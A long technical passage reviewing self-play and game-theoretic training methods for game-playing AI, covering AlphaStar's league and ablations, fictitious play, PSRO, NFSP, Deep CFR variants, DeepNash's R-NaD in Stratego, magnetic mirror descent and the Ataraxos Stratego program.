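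DeepMind compares three StarCraft units (Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals) to rock, paper and scissors, since each beats one of the others and loses to the other. It says learning can make a program more vulnerable to such counters. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so the program concentrates on those. Without practice, the other strategies look weaker than they are, and the program eventually drops them.

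Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the cycles can be extremely long, using strategies that communicate. Suppose each player can send *n* bits through harmless actions while both can still win or lose. Each strategy sends an identity number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of 2^*n* strategies. In ten minutes of StarCraft, a player making 60 tiny movements a second can send 36,000 bits.

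No sensible player would use such strategies, so the proof is weak evidence of how often cycles matter in practice. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with few cycles among the worst and best strategies and many among those of middling skill. They found this shape in small board games by playing about 1,000 programs against each other in each game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) suggests that cycles may be one reason human chess players get stuck at ratings between 1300 and 1700. The evidence for StarCraft is weaker because it comes from AlphaStar's own league, where DeepMind's training method partly determined the shape.

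If the hypothesis is right, a program needs enough varied opponents to cover the styles of play at its current level. In simulations by Czarnecki and colleagues, small populations kept cycling through the same strategies, while those above a critical size almost always reached the best strategy. A program that starts at a high level of skill needs fewer opponents, and imitating human players is one way to reach that level.

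### Fictitious play and response oracles

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, responds to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest one. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors starts with Rock and then chooses Paper. Naive self-play would switch to Scissors next. Fictitious play stays with Paper, because Paper averages 1/2 against a history of half Rock and half Paper, while Scissors averages zero. It switches to Scissors only when the history contains more than twice as much Paper as Rock. The runs of the same action keep getting longer, but each action's share of the history approaches a third.

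Fictitious self-play, the version of fictitious play for neural networks, trains the current network against an equal mixture of all its past versions. Its convergence guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the newest network. DeepMind entered single networks on the public server, so the guarantee would not have covered them even if training had followed the theory exactly.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put self-play and fictitious play into one framework, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

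1. Keep a collection of policies for each player and estimate, from simulated games, how each does against the others.
2. Use those results to assign each policy a probability of being chosen as an opponent.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and repeat.

The methods differ in step 2. Self-play puts all the probability on the newest policy, and fictitious play spreads it equally over the past ones. A third method, double oracle, uses a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player only chooses which policy to use. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may cope badly with situations the mixture never reaches, so they give every policy at least a small probability. They also note that training each new policy from scratch is slow because each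 one has to relearn the basics.

AlphaStar's league keeps the growing collection but trains several agents continuously and in parallel. Its main agents also have a more demanding aim than agents in PSRO. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) explains that a main agent has to beat everyone in the population, whereas PSRO trains against a subset chosen using game theory.

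### Three types of agent

The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, divided equally among the three races. All of them started from a network that imitated human players. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent, called a player, to serve as a future opponent. The table gives the rules Vinyals and colleagues used.

| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
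| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 × 10^9 steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older copies if it is winning too rarely | On beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 × 10^9 steps | Always, after each copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | On beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 × 10^9 steps | With 25% probability, after each copy |

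Only the main agents had to be good all-round players, and only they played people in the published test. A main exploiter could specialise in an early attack that most opponents would stop easily, as long as it beat the current main agents. A copy of that exploiter then joined the league, and the main agents had to learn a defence. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. They did not have to be robust, because no other agent trained specifically to beat them.

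Resetting the exploiters to human-like play kept them varied, because an exploiter that continued from its previous strategy would probably find variations on the same attack. Resets are practical only if an agent can quickly learn to beat strong opponents again, and starting from the imitation network made this possible. The league therefore relied on human games throughout training.

At the learner's speed of about 50,000 steps a second, 2 × 10^9 steps take about 11 hours, so each main agent added roughly two players a day. If every exploiter had also run to its time limit, the league would have ended with about 1,000 players. It had almost 900, which suggests that exploiters rarely reached their 70% targets early.

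Each of the league's 12 agents had the same hardware, so the exploiters, which never played a human in the test, used three-quarters of the training compute. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that in an attempt to reproduce the league with less hardware, a single exploiter period took more than ten days. The approach has nevertheless spread, even to poker. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses PPO to train a poker program against a league of its own past versions and some deliberately flawed opponents.

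### Choosing opponents by win rate

Fictitious self-play wastes many games on old versions that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), chooses opponents according to how well the agent does against them. If *x* is the agent's probability of beating opponent *B*, then

probability of playing *B* = *f*(*x*) / (sum of *f* over all possible opponents)

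with *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p* as the usual weighting. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero. A higher *p* concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the league, uses *p* = 2.

Suppose an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With *p* = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The agent therefore plays 0.64 ÷ 0.90, or 71%, of its games against the hardest opponent.

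| Agent's win rate | Equal mixture | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows a second weighting, which favours opponents about as strong as the agent. The league used it for main exploiters and for struggling main agents, since an agent that loses nearly every game learns little about what works.

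The weighting matters most when a successful attack is rare. In a league of 100 players, an agent might beat 99 of them 95% of the time but beat one exploiter only 10% of the time. Its average win rate would be 94%, and learning to beat the exploiter would raise that by less than one percentage point. If all opponents were chosen equally often, the exploiter would appear in one game in 100, so the agent could almost ignore it. With *p* = 2, the exploiter appears in 77% of games until the agent improves. PFSP therefore pushes the agent to raise its worst result instead of its average, which is closer to what an equilibrium strategy does.

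### What the human games contributed

A StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units usually does worse when it first tries aircraft. It has to build the right structures, produce the aircraft and learn to control them before the change improves its results, and random exploration is very unlikely to complete thousands of steps in the right order. DeepMind used human games in three ways to get around this problem.

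AlphaStar first learned by imitation, training on 971,000 replays from players in the top 22% to predict each action they took. From every replay, the team also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, which listed the first 20 buildings and units constructed and what appeared during the game. The network received this summary as an extra input, so it could learn many different strategies and switch between them. Further training on the 16,000 games won by very strong players raised its win rate against StarCraft's "elite" built-in opponent from 87% to 96%. Before any reinforcement learning, the imitation agents ranked above 84% of human players on average.

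The second was a penalty during reinforcement learning that grew as an agent's action probabilities moved further from those of the imitation network. This discouraged agents from forgetting human strategies that were not winning at the time but might become useful later.

The third was a set of extra rewards for the main agents. In some games, the system picked a strategy summary from a human replay and rewarded the agent for following it. The build-order reward depended on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's sequence into the human one. In the test against people, AlphaStar chose its own strategy.

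AlphaStar's only other reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. OpenAI Five learned without human games but relied on shaped rewards. Both teams therefore gave their programs, in different forms, human knowledge about which behaviour was worth exploring.

### The ablations

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the system separately in a much simpler setting, with one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss. Each experiment was limited to 10^10 steps, about a twentieth of what one agent processed in the full run. Except in experiments on the choice of opponents, all the agents were main agents that split their games equally between self-play and PFSP. The team measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins.

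The human data made the largest difference:

| Use of human data | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries and rewards for following them | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent scored higher on this scale than a player that never acts (0) but lower than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent (418). When the agent started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. The penalty added another 380, so continuing to explore human strategies mattered much more than starting with them.

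The table below compares ways of choosing opponents. The third column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. The last column gives relative population performance, a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues of the expected result when two whole leagues play each other, each using its best mixture of agents. A dash means the team did not report that figure.

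| Training opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions | Relative population performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% | – |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% | – |
| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% | – |
| Self-play and PFSP, half each | 1,540 | 71% | 6% |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 | – | 35% |
| The same, with main and league exploiters | 1,824 | – | 62% |

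Plain self-play did surprisingly well on Elo. It beat fictitious self-play by 376 points, probably because fictitious self-play is guaranteed to converge only in the long run and these runs were short. Adding PFSP to self-play gained only 21 points. But plain self-play forgot much more, winning just 46% of games against its most difficult past version. Elo can miss this weakness because it gives each player a single rating, as if the game were transitive.

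Adding both kinds of exploiter gained 284 rating points. This means winning 67% or 76% of games against the version without exploiters, depending on which of the paper's two slightly inconsistent forms of the rating formula one uses. That is a substantial improvement, but the comparison has weaknesses. Part of the test set came from early league exploiters in the full run, which may have favoured agents trained against similar opponents. If the step limit applied to each agent separately, the leagues with exploiters also used more computing power.

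The rise in population performance from 6% to 62% needs careful interpretation too. By definition, adding agents to a population can never lower its score, so a league with more kinds of agent has a built-in advantage. The score also describes the whole league, whereas a human opponent faces only one main agent.

Each AlphaStar agent learned from games played by slightly older versions of itself, which can make its updates inaccurate. The team tested corrections for this by training agents against a fixed set of opponents. An existing correction called V-trace gave a 49% win rate. A different way of updating the value estimates raised this to 73%, and a new rule for learning from stretches of play that went better than expected raised it to 82%. During training, the part of the network that predicted the result also received information about the opponent's units. Without that information,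 the win rate fell from 82% to 22%. This was a simple way to make hidden information less of a problem, because AlphaStar did not need the predictions when it played people.

The full run offers some evidence that the league worked at scale. Main exploiters became less successful over time, and main agents did better against 17 strategies kept out of training. Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Main agents made up roughly a quarter of the players, so if cycles had been equally common among them, there would have been tens of thousands. But there was no full-length run without exploiters for comparison. Some weaknesses also remained in the final version, according to MaNa, the professional who had beaten an earlier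 one.

### How far "brute force" fits

AlphaStar combined a very large amount of computing with new training methods and human data, so "brute force" fits the scale of its training but is a poor description of the program as a whole. It used more computing than any of the other four programs, in large part because of the league. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that having three types of agent greatly increases the computing needed for training. The league used that computing to find and correct weaknesses in a particular way, and the ablations suggest that the same algorithm without human games would have made almost no progress at the scale tested.

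The ablations don't show that every part was necessary. They cover one map and one match-up at small scale, and each part might help more or less over a full run. The score of 149 without human data comes from an agent rewarded mainly for winning, so it doesn't rule out success with shaped rewards like OpenAI Five's. The evidence for the exploiters is weaker than the evidence for human data, because the team never gave the main agents the exploiters' share of the compute. Later programs did well with smaller leagues, and later experiments suggest that well-tuned policy-gradient methods may not need a population of opponents.

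## Learning hidden-information games without search, from NFSP to DeepNash

The poker programs' methods are hard to carry over to other games. Abstraction takes expert knowledge, and Brown, Lerer and colleagues point out in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) that it is also circular, because grouping hands well requires knowing how to play them. Search takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has about 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. From 2016, researchers therefore looked for ways to train a neural network towards equilibrium through self-play alone.

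### Why ordinary self-play looked unpromising

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies in rock-paper-scissors. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that this problem extends to games with many moves. They studied a broad family of learning rules that favour the actions with the best record so far while keeping some variety. In two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability, these learners keep returning close to strategies they have already played and never converge.

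CFR's strategies also keep changing, but their average converges. A program that stores its strategy in a table can keep a running average. Strategies stored in neural networks are much harder to average, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their strategies.

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested ordinary self-play on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They used DQN, an algorithm known for learning to play Atari games. DQN always picks the action with the highest estimated value, which makes it predictable, and its strategy was highly exploitable. Its average strategy didn't approach equilibrium either, even with the best of 12 combinations of settings. However, DQN's failure is weak evidence about how a policy-gradient method such as PPO would do, because those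 methods learn probabilities for their actions.

### Neural Fictitious Self-Play

Heinrich and Silver's alternative, Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), adapts fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. Every agent has two networks:

- The best-response network uses recent games to learn how much each action is worth against the other agents.
- The average network learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses. It provides the final strategy.

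At the start of each game, the agent chooses the best-response network with 10% probability and the average network otherwise. It needs both because using only the average network would produce no new best responses to imitate, and using only the best-response network would turn the method into the DQN self-play that had failed. In Leduc, progress stalled when the agent chose each network half the time.

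The average network learns from a random sample of the agent's best responses over all of training, so early and late behaviour count equally. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent responses, training diverged. The full method reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc. An exact version of fictitious play needs about 1,000 passes through the whole game to match that.

Heinrich and Silver also trained NFSP on two-player limit hold'em, giving it only the cards and the betting history. It lost to the top three programs from a 2014 computer poker competition by 14, 17 and 52 mbb/game, with margins of error of about 9. The largest loss was about what professionals consider a sizable margin, so their description of NFSP as competitive with superhuman programs is generous. These results come from a version that always took the average network's most likely action. In tests during training,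 that version lost about 20 mbb/game to one of the three programs, while the average strategy lost about 50. The theory supports only the average strategy, and an opponent who adapted could exploit a player that always takes the same action in the same situation.

### Deep CFR and the problem of noisy regrets

Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a neural network in place of CFR's table of regrets. Each iteration has three steps:

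1. The program plays through thousands of hands, using external sampling as Libratus and Pluribus did.
2. At each decision, the network estimates the regret for every action from the cards and the betting, and regret matching turns these estimates into probabilities.
3. The program stores the regrets it measures and trains a new network from scratch on a sample from all iterations so far.

After the last iteration, a second network learns the average strategy.

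The regret network makes abstraction unnecessary. Flop hold'em has more than a billion information sets and the network has 98,948 parameters, so it must learn for itself which situations are alike. Its exploitability was 37 mbb/game, lower than NFSP's 47 and similar to that of an abstraction with 3.6 million buckets. In limit hold'em, it beat NFSP by 43 mbb/game and lost by 11 mbb/game to an abstraction with 330 million buckets. A network could therefore replace most of the expert knowledge behind a good poker abstraction with a small loss of strength.

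*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removed the second network and its errors. The method saves the regret network from every iteration and picks one at random for each game, which gives the average strategy exactly. It was less exploitable than Deep CFR and beat it in direct play.

External sampling tries every action for one player, which requires a perfect simulator that can return to earlier positions, as *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) notes. It also becomes impractical when there are many actions. Outcome sampling instead follows a single line of play and divides the result by the probability of sampling that line. Suppose the learning player makes ten decisions in a line, picking one of three actions at random each time. The program has a 1 in 59,049 (3^10) chance of following that line, so it must multiply the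 result by 59,049 when it does. The estimate is nearly always zero and occasionally enormous, which makes it very hard for a network to learn from.

*DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) reduced this noise by training another network to predict each action's value and correcting only the prediction error. Suppose an action is worth 5 and the program samples it 10% of the time. Without a prediction, the estimate is 5/0.1 = 50 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. With a prediction of 4, it is 4 + (5 − 4)/0.1 = 14 one time in ten and 4 otherwise. Both average 5, but the second varies much less. In Leduc, DREAM matched Steinberger's earlier method without a simulator and needed about a hundredth as many samples as NFSP.

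DREAM still divides by small probabilities, and its theoretical bound grows exponentially with the number of decisions in a game. *ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removed the division by using the predicted values directly and choosing the learning player's actions from a fixed distribution throughout training. Some information sets then count more than others, but the method still converges if the predictions are accurate. Its regret estimates varied far less than DREAM's, and it won more than 90% of its games against DREAM and NFSP in dark chess, a form of chess with hidden pieces.

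### Regularised Nash Dynamics

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, uses neither sampled regrets nor averaging. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) wanted the network's latest strategy to converge so that they could use the final network directly. They also wanted to avoid human games, shaped rewards and training against past versions, which had helped stabilise AlphaStar and OpenAI Five but had little theory behind them.

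Their algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference strategy and change the game's rewards to penalise departures from it.
2. Train by self-play until the strategy settles at the equilibrium of the altered game.
3. Make that equilibrium the new reference and start again.

Suppose a player chooses action *a* with probability π(*a*), the opponent chooses *b* with probability σ(*b*), and the reference probabilities are π₀(*a*) and σ₀(*b*). If *u*(*a*, *b*) is the player's ordinary reward, then

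altered reward = *u*(*a*, *b*) − η ln[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] + η ln[σ(*b*)/σ₀(*b*)]

where η sets the strength of the penalty. DeepNash used η = 0.2. A player pays for an action it chooses more often than the reference does and earns a bonus for one it chooses less often. The last term gives the player whatever the opponent pays, which keeps the game zero-sum.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this stops the cycling. Suppose two identical players choose Rock 60% of the time and Paper and Scissors 20% each. Under the learning rule that R-NaD builds on, each action's probability grows at a percentage rate equal to its advantage, which is how much better it does than the strategy does on average. The product of the three probabilities therefore grows at a rate equal to the sum of the three advantages.

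Against this opponent, Rock is worth 0, Paper 0.4 and Scissors −0.4, and the average is 0. The advantages add up to zero, as they do for any strategy the copies share. The product of the three probabilities therefore stays at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The product at equilibrium is 1/27, or about 0.037, so the copies keep circling the equilibrium and never reach it.

The next table adds the penalty, with a reference that plays each action a third of the time. It leaves out the opponent's term, which is the same on average for all three actions.

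| Action | Ordinary value | Penalty or bonus | Altered value | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −0.118 | −0.118 | −0.088 |
| Paper | 0.4 | +0.102 | 0.502 | 0.532 |
| Scissors | −0.4 | +0.102 | −0.298 | −0.268 |

The advantages now add up to 0.176, so the product rises. With this reference, the sum is positive for every strategy except equal thirds. Play still swings from Rock towards Paper and then Scissors, but it spirals inwards to equilibrium.

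In this example the reference was already the right answer. With any other reference, the penalty also pulls the altered game's equilibrium away from the real one, which is why R-NaD has to move the reference. Starting from a reference of 60% Rock, 20% Paper and 20% Scissors, with η = 0.2, solving the altered game three times gives:

| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
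| First reference | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.40 |
| After one round | 36.0% | 38.4% | 25.6% | 0.10 |
| After two rounds | 31.2% | 35.9% | 32.8% | 0.05 |
| After three rounds | 32.6% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 0.01 |

A larger η makes each round settle faster but keeps its result closer to the old reference, so more rounds may be necessary.

The 2020 paper proved that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof covers only games in which every equilibrium gives every action some probability, though the paper conjectured that the result holds more generally. Stratego almost certainly falls outside the proof, since good players never make certain moves. Measuring DeepNash's exploitability is impractical in a game that large, so the evidence that it came close to equilibrium is its record against opponents.

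### DeepNash at the Stratego board

In Stratego, players try to capture the opponent's flag. They can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board. A game often takes hundreds of moves, which would make the corrections in methods like DREAM extremely noisy.

DeepNash learned both to arrange its pieces and to move them, starting from random play. It updated its reference policy every 10,000 to 100,000 training updates, shifting gradually from the old penalty to the new one to avoid sudden changes. Even with better theory, training took 1,024 TPU nodes and probably cost millions of dollars.

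The trained network gave small probabilities to obvious blunders. A 0.1% chance of a blunder on each move adds up to a 39% chance of at least one over 500 moves. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed any action with a probability below 3%. They also added some hand-written rules. One concerns the Spy, the only lower-ranked movable piece that can capture the top-ranked Marshal. The rule assumes that a Spy would attack a Marshal it could identify, so if a piece passes up that chance, DeepNash stops treating it as a possible Spy. Another rule looks two steps ahead and rejects moves that look like clear mistakes. It affected fewer than 1.5% of turns in the matches against people, so DeepNash played essentially without search.

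Vincent de Boer, a former three-time world champion and co-author of the paper, helped find the weaknesses that some of these rules were meant to fix. The look-ahead rule and the memory rule made no significant difference when DeepNash played a copy of itself without them, but they seemed to prevent mistakes against people. Self-play had therefore left weaknesses that more self-play would not easily have revealed.

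DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs, but none of those had got beyond amateur level. In the more important test, over two weeks in April 2022 on the online games site Gravon, it won 42 of 50 ranked matches and came third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. The team left three matches out of the rating calculation, two because an earlier version had played them and one because of a human error. Counting all three as additional losses would lower the win rate only from 84% to 79%.

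The quality of the opposition is a bigger problem. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most players had left Gravon by then. The site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people, and DeepNash's opponents were far below the top human level. They didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses peculiar to one. They also didn't know that its strategy was fixed and that they could therefore repeat any trick that worked.

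At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash played demonstration games against people who knew what it was. It won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. With so few games, the drop in win rate from 84% to 68% could be chance. Its losses to the strongest players are more informative, especially since de Boer had expected it to do very well at a world championship.

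Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, Ataraxos, so they had an interest in finding fault with DeepNash. But the short ranking list and the championship results don't depend on their judgement, and together they support calling DeepNash "expert" but not "superhuman". The 2022 paper claimed only expert level. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs can't play each other.

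## Simple policy gradients re-tested, and Stratego beaten for under $8,000

NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD all grew out of the belief that ordinary policy-gradient self-play fails in games with hidden information. Later work suggests it fails mainly when the training settings are wrong. The strongest evidence is Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned with a modified PPO and beat the game's most successful player.

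### Magnetic mirror descent

Ataraxos uses an update rule called magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. At each update, the new policy π is the one that maximises

average of *q*(*a*) under π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_old)

Here *q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* against the opponent's current policy, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The α term pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, the "magnet", which usually gives every action the same probability. The last term limits how far one update can move the policy, and a larger step size η allows a larger move. The solution is

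new π(*a*) ∝ [π_old(*a*) × ρ(*a*)^(αη) × e^(η*q*(*a*))]^(1/(1 + αη))

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to one.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how α and η interact. The two copies again choose Rock 60% of the time and the other actions 20% each, so the product of the three probabilities has to rise from 0.024 to 0.037. The table shows how one update changes that product when the magnet gives each action a probability of one third.

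| Pull towards the magnet (α) | Step size (η) | Change in the product | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | −9.1% | Away from equilibrium |
| 0.2 | 1 | +6.2% | Towards equilibrium |
| 0.02 | 1 | −7.3% | Away from equilibrium |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | +0.03% | Towards equilibrium |

With a weak pull, a large step overshoots and play spirals outwards. Close to equilibrium in this game, the largest safe step is roughly six times α. The general theorem guarantees convergence only for η up to α/*L*², where *L* measures how strongly a change in one player's policy affects the other's values. In rock-paper-scissors, *L* is 1.

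A strong pull is safe but gives the wrong answer in most games. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where Scissors doubles the stakes, the equilibrium is 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors. With α = 1, MMD settles at 42.7%, 30.6% and 26.7%, with an exploitability of 0.23. With α = 0.1, it settles at 41.3%, 38.6% and 20.1%, and exploitability falls to 0.017.

So α has to shrink, and η has to shrink with it. But starting with small values would be very slow. The theorem guarantees that the distance to the solution halves every 18 updates when both are 0.2, but only every 1,700 or so when both are 0.02. It is therefore best to start with a strong pull and large steps and reduce both during training.

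The theory covers only a fixed α, so it doesn't apply to this recipe. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence proof is known for MMD when α shrinks or the magnet moves. R-NaD has such a proof for some games. In experiments, however, MMD did about as well as CFR on four small games, the largest with 9,300 positions.

PPO already has rough equivalents of both penalties. Clipping limits the size of each update, and the bonus for varied actions pulls the policy towards giving every action equal probability. This raised the possibility that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons only because researchers had set the bonus too low.

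### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They compared three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, MMD and a PPO variant called PPG) with NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD. For each of the seven algorithms, they drew 50 random combinations of settings and trained each combination three times on each of five games. They then trained the best five combinations for each algorithm and game ten more times from new random starting points, so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took more than 345,000 CPU-hours, which would cost about $4,000 at the price of Pluribus's server.

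The five games were Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player, and hidden-move versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of the board, each under two sets of rules. The games have 6 million to 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em, the usual test for earlier methods. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in these games in under two minutes, so they did not need to rely on matches between programs, which can be misleading when strategies form cycles.

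NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD did not outperform the generic methods. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game and PSRO in most. NFSP and R-NaD came close to the generic methods or matched them in a few cases. PPO, MMD and PPG were about equal.

The next table gives exploitability in two of the games, on a scale where 1 means losing every game to a worst-case opponent. The MMD figures come from a check of the team's code against the 2022 results. They use an approximate worst-case opponent, so the true values may be higher.

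| Method | Noughts and crosses with hidden moves | Hex with hidden moves (a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSRO, median of 50 settings | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PSRO, level that the best 10% of settings reached | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| MMD | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Discounted CFR, 512 iterations | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

Discounted CFR, in the last row, was more than 100 times less exploitable than MMD. It stores a separate strategy for every information set, and in games small enough to allow this, the poker researchers' approach is still far better than policy gradients.

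The size of the bonus for varied actions mattered a lot. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with a bonus coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Anyone who ran PPO with those defaults would have concluded that it doesn't work in these games.

The comparison may still have favoured the generic methods. Their random settings centred on a coefficient of 0.05, which the 2022 paper had already found to work, whereas NFSP's centred on values for tiny Leduc hold'em. Most settings varied only between an eighth and eight times the starting value, so good settings for the other methods may lie outside the range. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge this. As a further check, they let PSRO train each new policy for up to 20 times longer, but it got worse, with a median exploitability of 1 in all four board games.

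They also tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, and all the algorithms were still improving when training stopped. The games are short, and four of them are similar. In one version of Hex, the first player can always win with a fixed plan and has no need to bluff. The results are good evidence that researchers had dismissed PPO too early, but they can't show that it works in a game with hundreds of moves and 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces.

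### How Ataraxos learns

Samuel Sokota, who co-led the work on MMD, also led the team behind Ataraxos. The team first posted its results in November 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on 30 September 2026, according to Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

Ataraxos learns from self-play alone, starting from random play. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, then a move network plays the game. The move network learns by playing from the setup network's boards, and the setup network learns from the results which setups work. The networks are small, with 12.6 million and 14.7 million parameters, compared with OpenAI Five's 159 million.

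Both networks use PPO's clipped objective, with the same limit of ε = 0.2 as OpenAI Five, and a penalty for moving too far from the policy that played the games. The move network also pays a penalty for departing from a magnet that picks a piece at random and then a random legal move for it. In training round *t*, that penalty has a strength of

0.05 / *t*^0.3

The run had about 42,000 rounds of some 5 million moves each, so the penalty's strength fell from 0.05 to about 0.002, a factor of 24. The learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network's parameters, fell from 10^−4 to 5 × 10^−6, a factor of 20. Over the whole run, the two shrank by almost the same proportion, much as the theory of MMD recommends.

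Ataraxos remained weak when the team reduced the penalties too slowly. When the team reduced them too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, and it stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also trains on only a quarter of its own moves, those with the largest estimated advantages, whether positive or negative. This made each round about 2.5 times as fast. It also improved learning per game and the final level of play, and Sokota and colleagues say these improvements need further investigation. One plausible reason for them is that most moves hardly affect the result, so training on them adds mainly noise.

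In tests with three random starting points, removing the learning-rate schedule, the penalty schedule or the selection of moves materially weakened the program. The team did not retune the other settings after each removal, so a program designed from the start without one of these parts might lose less strength.

### Search as one more learning update

In 2022 DeepMind judged tree search not scalable enough for Stratego, where a method like ReBeL's would need a probability for every possible arrangement. Ataraxos instead samples a few plausible arrangements, using a third network that the team trained on finished self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Each move then takes four steps:

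1. The belief network generates possible identities for the opponent's pieces. The number of samples is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
2. For every legal move and every sample, the move network plays both sides until 40 moves have passed, then estimates the result.
3. Ataraxos averages these estimates to get a value *q*(*a*) for each legal move.
4. It applies one MMD update to the move network's probabilities in this position and picks a move at random from the new ones.

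With the settings from the match, the update is

new π(*a*) ∝ e^(*q*(*a*)/0.022) × π_network(*a*)^(10/11) × ρ(*a*)^(1/11)

If two moves are otherwise equally likely and one is worth 0.01 more on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), that move becomes 58% more likely than the other.

Like chess-style search, this method assumes that both players will keep playing in a fixed way. It avoids the worst of the resulting errors by limiting how far it shifts the probabilities. The next table shows what happens without that limit. The team measured Elo against a fixed reference opponent.

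| Version | Seconds per move on one H100 GPU | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Search as in the match | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| 200 playouts of 10 moves | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| No pull towards the magnet | 1.26 | 2,174 |
| Beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| No penalty for leaving the move network's policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

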